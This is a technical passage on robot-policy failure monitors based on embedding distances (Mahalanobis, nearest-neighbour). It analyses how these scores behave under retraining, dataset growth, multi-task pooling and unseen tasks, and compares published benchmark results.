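The formulas so far assume that the policy stays the same. Retraining can change every coordinate of its embeddings. A scene that the old network placed at (10, 0) might now be at (0, 10), about 14 units from its stored embedding, even though the scene hasn't changed. The monitor therefore has to run the new network over all the reference images again.

Even after this step, an old nearest-neighbour threshold may not fit. If the new network produces features twice as large, all Euclidean distances double. Cosine distances stay the same under such a change of scale, and an unregularised Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change. If every embedding e becomes Ae, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ and the matrices cancel:

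(Ae − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ae − Aμ) = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ).

Retraining rarely makes a purely linear change, so this invariance doesn't remove the need for a new threshold.

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) retrained a policy on growing datasets and measured Mahalanobis distances each time. In their system, an operator watches the policy and takes control when it is about to fail. The robot records the correction as a short new demonstration. One task was to scoop rice from one bowl into another for 45 seconds.

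| Training data | Rice transferred (g), mean ± standard deviation over ten trials |
|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 4.0 ± 4.0 |
| 40 full demonstrations | 19.8 ± 12.9 |
| 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 ± 11.0 |
| 60 full demonstrations | 41.0 ± 13.5 |
| 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 ± 9.4 |

For each dataset, Moletta and colleagues fitted a mean and covariance to 1,056-dimensional embeddings from the policy trained on that dataset. The policy trained on 20 demonstrations had the highest average distance and the worst performance, and adding demonstrations generally lowered the distance. In one trial, that policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. In the same trial, the distances for the two policies trained on 60 demonstrations or takeovers started at about 40 and stayed much lower than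 that peak.

Among the better policies, distance did not predict performance. The datasets with and without takeovers had similar average distances at each size, yet the takeovers helped. The evidence for this is stronger at size 40 (35.4 g against 19.8 g) than at size 60, where the 8 g difference is small compared with the variation between trials. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at identifying states such as being stuck than at predicting final performance. The distance also peaked near the end of good trials, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera.

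All three causes could contribute to the general fall in distance. The larger datasets cover more situations, each policy has its own embedding space, and the estimates improve. The 60 full demonstrations last 869 seconds, so at ten frames per second they would give about 8,700 frames, and 20 would give about 2,900. If these frames were independent, the formula for new data would predict a fall in D from about 41 with 20 demonstrations to 35 with 60, without any change in behaviour. Correlated frames would make the fall larger, and so would the robust estimator that Moletta and colleagues used, because it fits the covariance to the most compact part of the data.

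Comparisons across dataset sizes can also make a distance look like a better predictor than it is. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, the policy succeeded less often at test placements farther from the training data, with a correlation of −0.65 between distance and success over 50 combinations of placement and dataset size. But more data shortened the distances and improved the policy, so distance and success would be correlated even if distance had no effect. For the smallest dataset alone, the correlation was −0.63, but it was based on ten placements and was narrowly short of significance at the 5% level.

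### When more data hide failures

A larger dataset usually covers more states and actions, which, as Santhanam and colleagues note, makes the policy more likely to succeed. It can also contain more mistakes, so the number of similar bad frames may grow to k or more. If one demonstration in 100 includes a dropped object, and each drop leaves three similar frames, then 100 demonstrations contain three such frames and 2,000 contain 60, even though the share of mistakes is the same. With k = 5, a new drop gets a low distance score against the larger set because its five nearest neighbours are all frames from earlier drops.

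A Gaussian fit depends on the share of failures in the reference set. If 5% of the reference embeddings are failures that lie 10 standard deviations from the rest along one direction, the mean shifts by 0.5 and the variance rises from 1 to 5.75. The next failure of this kind then adds 9.5²/5.75, or 15.7, to D², instead of the 100 it would add without those failures in the set. In 1,024 dimensions, where nominal values of D² have a standard deviation of about 45, this increase would go unnoticed.

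Data from operator takeovers carry this risk by design. When the operator steps in, the system of Moletta and colleagues also saves the observations from just before the intervention, to preserve the context. Those frames show a policy about to fail, so if a monitor uses the whole training set as its reference, the states leading up to that failure count as nominal. An engineer could keep the frames for training but leave them out of the reference set.

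It is less clear whether the recovery that follows should count as nominal. A low score is correct if the retrained policy can recover from the same state. If it hasn't learned the recovery, the policy can fail despite the low score, and the distance alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Adding demonstrations of valid new behaviour can also make a single Gaussian miss failures, as with the two routes around an obstacle. Suppose the object's starting position varies around one spot with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An object 15 cm to one side then adds 56 to D². If we add the same number of demonstrations at each of two new spots, 30 cm to the left and right of the first, the variance rises from 4 to 604 cm². The same object then adds only 0.4, although no demonstration had an object there.

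The policy can also improve in conditions that the new data don't cover. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for the hybrid policy, then trained the policy further. Success rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in those conditions, and by a factor of 2 to 5 under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no demonstrations. A reference set built from the enlarged dataset would contain no examples of those colours, so a distance score might keep raising alarms where the policy had become more reliable.

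### Recalibrating after growth

Setting a new threshold takes less work if the policy has not changed. If only the reference set has grown, the old calibration rollouts still show how the current policy behaves. The engineer can score the stored embeddings from those rollouts against the new reference set and recompute the threshold without running the robot.

After retraining, the old rollouts are no longer enough to set the alarm threshold. The new network can process their images, but those images show where the old policy took the robot, so the bound on false alarms no longer applies. Setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 new successful rollouts. For a team that retrains every week, collecting these rollouts may be a bigger burden than computing the score.

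## How the scores change as one policy covers more tasks

A VLA can stack blocks, open drawers and press buttons with one set of weights, so the embeddings of its demonstrations form many groups. A Gaussian fitted to all of them gives different Mahalanobis distances than a Gaussian fitted to one task, even if every task has plenty of data.

### A covariance pooled over tasks

Suppose task k supplies a share p_k of the reference embeddings, with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and let μ be the mean over all K tasks. For an embedding e from task k,

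e − μ = (e − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ).

The first part averages zero within the task, so its products with the second part cancel when we average over the task's embeddings. What remains is

Σ_pooled = W + B

W = p_1 Σ_1 + … + p_K Σ_K

B = p_1 (μ_1 − μ)(μ_1 − μ)ᵀ + … + p_K (μ_K − μ)(μ_K − μ)ᵀ.

W is the average covariance within a task, and B is the spread of the task means.

Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 within each task and 24 between the task means, so the pooled variance is 25. If a failure moves the embedding 4 units from its own task's centre, D² is 16 under that task's Gaussian. Under the pooled Gaussian, D² averages only (24 + 16)/25 = 1.6 over the tasks. Nominal embeddings average 1 in both cases, so pooling makes the failure much harder to distinguish from nominal behaviour.

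The effect on a particular task can be worse than the average. With two tasks centred at −4.9 and 4.9, a failure that moves an embedding 4 units from its task's centre gets a D² of 3.2 if it moves away from the pooled mean, but only 0.03 if it moves towards it. A normal embedding at either centre gets 0.96, so a failure towards the pooled mean gets a lower anomaly score than normal behaviour.

When the feature space has many dimensions, the damage is confined to the directions in which the task means differ, and the differences among K task means span at most K − 1 directions. With ten tasks and 1,024 features, at least 1,015 directions are unaffected. Some failures, however, lie in the affected directions. When a robot reaches for the wrong object, its embedding moves towards those of a task in which that object is the right one, although the different instruction should keep the embeddings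 somewhat apart. Podolinsky and colleagues found that 37% of GR00T's failures on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, involved the wrong object.

### Separate references for each task

Fitting one Gaussian per task removes B, but each task then needs enough data to estimate its own covariance. Podolinsky and colleagues use embeddings of 6,144 numbers, so each covariance matrix takes about 150 MB, and 200 tasks would take 30 GB. Their reference set has only about 600 to 800 embeddings per task, including those from failures, so none of these matrices would be invertible without regularisation.

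A simpler option keeps a separate mean for each task but shares one covariance. The engineer subtracts each embedding's own task mean and fits W to all the differences together, as Lee and colleagues did with image classes. In the one-dimensional example, the failure scores 16 again. However, every task is now scored with the same averaged covariance, even if some tasks vary much more than others. Suppose a precise insertion task has a variance of 0.25 along some feature and a loose wiping task has a variance of 4, which average 2.125. A deviation of 2 then scores 1.9 in both tasks, when it should score 16 during insertion and 1 during wiping.

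Both kinds of reference require identifying the task the robot is performing, usually from the instruction. Without an instruction, the monitor can take the smallest distance over all tasks, but then a robot performing the wrong task correctly gets a normal score. This problem grows with the number of tasks. If the task centres are only 2 units apart, a deviation of 4 lands exactly on another centre and scores zero.

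The nearest-neighbour score involves a similar choice between searching all stored embeddings and searching only those recorded under the same instruction. Searching all of them requires no task labels and lets a reach recorded in one task count as normal in another, which helps if some tasks have few demonstrations. Filtering by instruction makes the search faster and prevents matches with the wrong task. However, each task then needs enough demonstrations of its own, and a reworded instruction counts as a new task unless the software maps it to the original.

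### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed another way to combine the two kinds of Gaussian. They worked with image classifiers, but replacing classes with tasks gives

RMD(e) = min over k of D²_k(e) − D²_pooled(e),

where D²_k uses the task mean μ_k and the shared covariance W. Apart from a constant, this is twice the difference between two log densities, one for all the data together and one for the closest task. Along a direction in which the task means coincide, both distances contribute the same amount and cancel out. Only directions that distinguish the tasks affect the score.

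The table uses the two tasks centred at −4.9 and 4.9 and adds a second feature with mean 0 and variance 1 in both tasks.

| Embedding | Pooled D² | Own task D² | Closest task D² | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, normal: (−4.9, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Task A, off course: (−0.9, 0) | 0.03 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Task B's motion during task A: (4.9, 0) | 0.96 | 96 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Task A, object slips: (−4.9, 6) | 37 | 36 | 36 | −0.96 |
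| New task C, normal: (10, 0) | 4 | – | 26 | 22 |
| New task D, normal: (4.9, 6) | 37 | – | 36 | −0.96 |

The relative distance correctly accepts the normal run of task D, whose only novelty is in the shared second feature, but it wrongly accepts the slip in task A for the same reason. Features common to all classes may be mostly irrelevant background for an image classifier, but for a robot they may include whether the gripper is holding anything. The VLA comparisons described below did not test this score, so its value for robot monitors is still unknown.

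### Scoring a task with no reference data

A monitor that uses one Gaussian per task, or filters its search by instruction, can't score a new task because it has no reference for it. An unfiltered nearest-neighbour search or a distance to the closest task still gives a score, but that score includes the gap between the new task and the old ones. In the table, a normal run of task C scores 26 against the closest task, which is higher than the score for the failure at (−0.9, 0).

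The pooled Gaussian is the most tolerant of task C because B already includes differences between tasks. If a new task's mean comes from the same distribution as the old tasks' means, its normal embeddings have the same average D² as the reference data along that feature. But B covers only the directions in which the old tasks differed. A new object or an unfamiliar background can move the embedding in other directions, as in task D, and the distance is then large even though the difference is harmless.

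If a new task adds the same amount to every rollout's score, the AUROC within that task doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same. But the added amount can lower the AUROC when an evaluation mixes several new tasks. Suppose successes score 10 and failures 14 on one task, while successes score 20 and failures 24 on another. The AUROC is 1 for each task but only 0.75 for both together, because failures on the first task score lower than successes on the second. A threshold carried over from familiar tasks might also flag every rollout of both new tasks.

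### SAFE's comparison of seen and unseen tasks

*SAFE* tests how well failure scores transfer to tasks withheld from the reference data. Three of its four simulated tests use LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. The VLAs were OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0, which succeeded in 54%, 60% and 85% of rollouts, respectively. In each repetition, the researchers withheld three randomly chosen tasks. They used 60% of the rollouts from the other seven tasks as reference data and the remaining 40% to measure performance on seen tasks.

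In the fourth test, the researchers ran a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to match real robot setups. They used two robots, with four tasks each and 100 rollouts per task, and withheld one task per robot. They repeated every simulated test three times with different tasks withheld. On a real Franka arm, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, withheld three, and repeated the split five times.

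They compared the distances against two probes, which are small trained networks. SAFE-MLP maps each embedding to a number between 0 and 1 and sums these numbers over the rollout. Its training raises the totals of failed rollouts and lowers those of successful ones. SAFE-LSTM also keeps a memory of earlier embeddings. The table gives the average AUROC over the four simulated tests and the AUROC on the real robot.

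| Score | Simulated, seen | Simulated, unseen | Real robot, seen | Real robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| Euclidean kNN | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.603 |
| Cosine kNN | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.644 | 0.584 | 0.519 | 0.499 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |

On seen tasks in simulation, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are about as good as the trained probes. On unseen tasks, performance falls by 0.13 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.07 for cosine nearest neighbours and 0.03 for SAFE-MLP. *SAFE* says the probes do better because they extract abstract information from the features more effectively. Training can teach a probe to ignore features that only identify the task, whereas a Mahalanobis distance weights each direction only by its spread.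 These drops are probably a little exaggerated, because the researchers tuned every method on the seen-task test rollouts.

The average hides large differences between the simulated tests. These are the results on unseen tasks:

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Euclidean kNN | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
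| Cosine kNN | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Most of SAFE-MLP's average lead over cosine nearest neighbours comes from SimplerEnv, and on π0-FAST all three distances beat SAFE-MLP. The results depend heavily on which tasks the researchers withheld. On π0, the standard deviation over repetitions was between 0.12 and 0.17 for all four scores, so the small differences there mean little.

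The Mahalanobis distance did worst on SimplerEnv, where its AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.528. The standard deviation was 0.32 over only three repetitions, so at least one repetition must have had an AUROC below 0.35, meaning that successes usually scored higher than failures. A gap between tasks can't explain this result, because each AUROC here comes from rollouts of a single withheld task.

One possible explanation is that success on one task can look like failure on another. Two of the SimplerEnv tasks are opening a drawer and closing it, so a drawer that ends up closed means failure on the first and success on the second. If closing is the withheld task, its successes may resemble recorded failures to open the drawer. *SAFE* doesn't report results for individual tasks, so this is only a guess.

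All of these distances also use recorded failures, so the figures for unseen tasks show whether failures on new tasks resemble failures on old ones. A distance from successes alone might do worse when scores are compared across several new tasks, because the novelty of each task would no longer cancel out.

How much failures resemble each other also seems to vary by policy. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view, whatever the task. These failures share one region in *SAFE*'s two-dimensional plots. The plots for the real robot don't clearly separate successes from failures, and *SAFE* suggests that failures on such diverse tasks have no common meaning. This fits the low AUROC of every method on the real robot, including the trained probes.

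### Repeating the tests in 2026

Podolinsky and colleagues compared the same distances with their own probe, VLA-TuG, again with recorded failures. On their measure of early detection, an uninformative score gets at most about 20 out of 100. On LIBERO-X, they withheld tasks in three ways. "New task" withholds individual tasks, though similar ones may remain. "New signature" withholds combinations of features such as skill, object type and landmark, though each feature still appears in other tasks. "New skill" withholds a whole kind of behaviour, such as stacking. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

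| Test | Mahalanobis | Euclidean kNN | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 85.7 / 40.2 | 73.1 / 24.2 | 75.1 / 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.7 / 29.2 | 56.0 / 23.1 | 70.5 / 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 69.6 / 30.6 | 70.5 / 28.5 | 67.9 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new signature | 64.4 / 22.3 | 65.4 / 19.7 | 67.0 / 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 71.2 / 15.9 | 68.5 / 19.0 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| Real robot, GR00T | 43.0 / 19.6 | 45.1 / 8.3 | 47.6 / 25.8 |

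The losses are much larger than in *SAFE*. On unseen tasks, the Mahalanobis distance scores 26 on average and Euclidean nearest neighbours score 20, which is close to useless. On LIBERO-X, the Mahalanobis distance performs steadily worse as the withheld tasks become less like the others, and for new skills it is no better than chance. The real-robot figures are less reliable because each repetition had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration.

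Podolinsky and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the successes of all seen tasks and another to the failures, so these results also bear on the pooled covariance. With GR00T, the Mahalanobis distance scored 70.7 on seen tasks with seven LIBERO-10 tasks pooled, and 69.6 with 175 LIBERO-X tasks pooled. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but there is no sign of the severe loss in the one-dimensional example. Perhaps this is because differences among 175 task means affect at most 174 of the 6,144 directions. On unseen tasks, the scores were 29.2 and 30.6, so the larger number of reference tasks did not clearly help.

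VLA-TuG did better on unseen tasks partly because of how Podolinsky and colleagues labelled its training data. They labelled the steps of a failed rollout as failure up to the mistake and excluded the steps after it. When they instead labelled all steps of failed rollouts as failure, as *SAFE* does, the same network's result on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. That is close to the result for Euclidean nearest neighbours, so a trained network doesn't necessarily transfer better than a distance score. The distance scores might also improve if their failure sets excluded the steps after the mistake.

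Park, Li and colleagues (2026) report less consistent losses in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. They also added failure embeddings to the distances, but measured balanced accuracy at conformal thresholds, averaged over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, is a small recurrent network trained to push the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in a successful one, so it doesn't have to treat every step of a failure as abnormal. VLABench is a simulated benchmark, and Cube and Kitchen are two sets of tasks on a real xArm 6 robot. Each pair again lists seen tasks first, then unseen tasks.

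| Test | Mahalanobis | Cosine kNN | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Cube, π0.5 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

The Mahalanobis distance's balanced accuracy drops by about 0.15 from seen to unseen tasks in three of the five tests and hardly changes in the other two. Cosine nearest neighbours average about 0.65 on both seen and unseen tasks, and on VLABench they improve from 0.54 to 0.70. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so the 0.54 on seen tasks may come from a badly placed threshold. Still, these results count against the idea that every distance score must get worse on every new task.

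*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) didn't test Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance. The closest score in its comparison is logpZO, the learned density score, fitted to both successes and failures. Only three LIBERO-10 tasks were seen, and the other seven were withheld. From seen to unseen tasks, logpZO's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.67 on π0 and from 0.90 to 0.81 on π0-FAST. On OpenVLA, it was already close to chance on seen tasks, at 0.56, and was 0.55 on unseen ones. The main version of the paper's own detector, trained with labels for individual timesteps, had an AUROC of only 0.50 on unseen OpenVLA tasks, though it reached 0.82 and 0.83 with the other two policies.

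Learned scores don't solve the threshold problem on new tasks either. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG on seen LIBERO-X tasks, with a conformal threshold meant to allow 20% false alarms. It flagged 19% of successes on seen tasks but 37% on unseen ones. They also tried a procedure that uses recorded failures to control missed detections as well as false alarms. This procedure gives no threshold if the calibration data can't support both targets. With the same 20% target, it gave a threshold in only 7 of 14 runs, and the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within the target in 5 of those 7.

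### An unseen task is not a failure

*SAFE* argues against treating every rollout of an unseen task as a failure, because many succeed. In the evaluations it cites, VLAs succeed on 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones, so flagging every new task would stop many rollouts that would have succeeded.

The same figures show how an evaluation that mixes familiar and new tasks can make a novelty detector look like a failure detector. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at familiar tasks, of which 85 succeed, and 100 attempts at new tasks, of which 45 succeed. A detector that flags all the attempts at new tasks, and only those, catches 55 of the 70 failures, a recall of 0.79, but also flags 45 of the 130 successes. Its AUROC is 0.72 over all the rollouts but 0.50 among the new tasks alone, because it gives all of those rollouts the same score. The studies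 above avoid this problem by reporting results for familiar and new tasks separately.

The objection is strongest for a score that triggers an automatic stop. If every rollout of a new task starts with a large distance, that distance can't show which rollouts will fail. It still shows that the reference data do not cover the current situation and that the policy's usual success rate may not apply, so an operator could watch more closely or slow the robot down.

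Subtracting the distance at the start of the rollout might help, since it would remove a constant gap, though not one that changes as the robot moves from reaching to grasping. Recording successful rollouts of the new task and adding some of them to the reference set is more reliable. The rest can be used to set a threshold for that task, which again takes at least 19 successes for a 5% false-alarm rate. A policy that attempts hundreds of tasks would need thousands of such rollouts.
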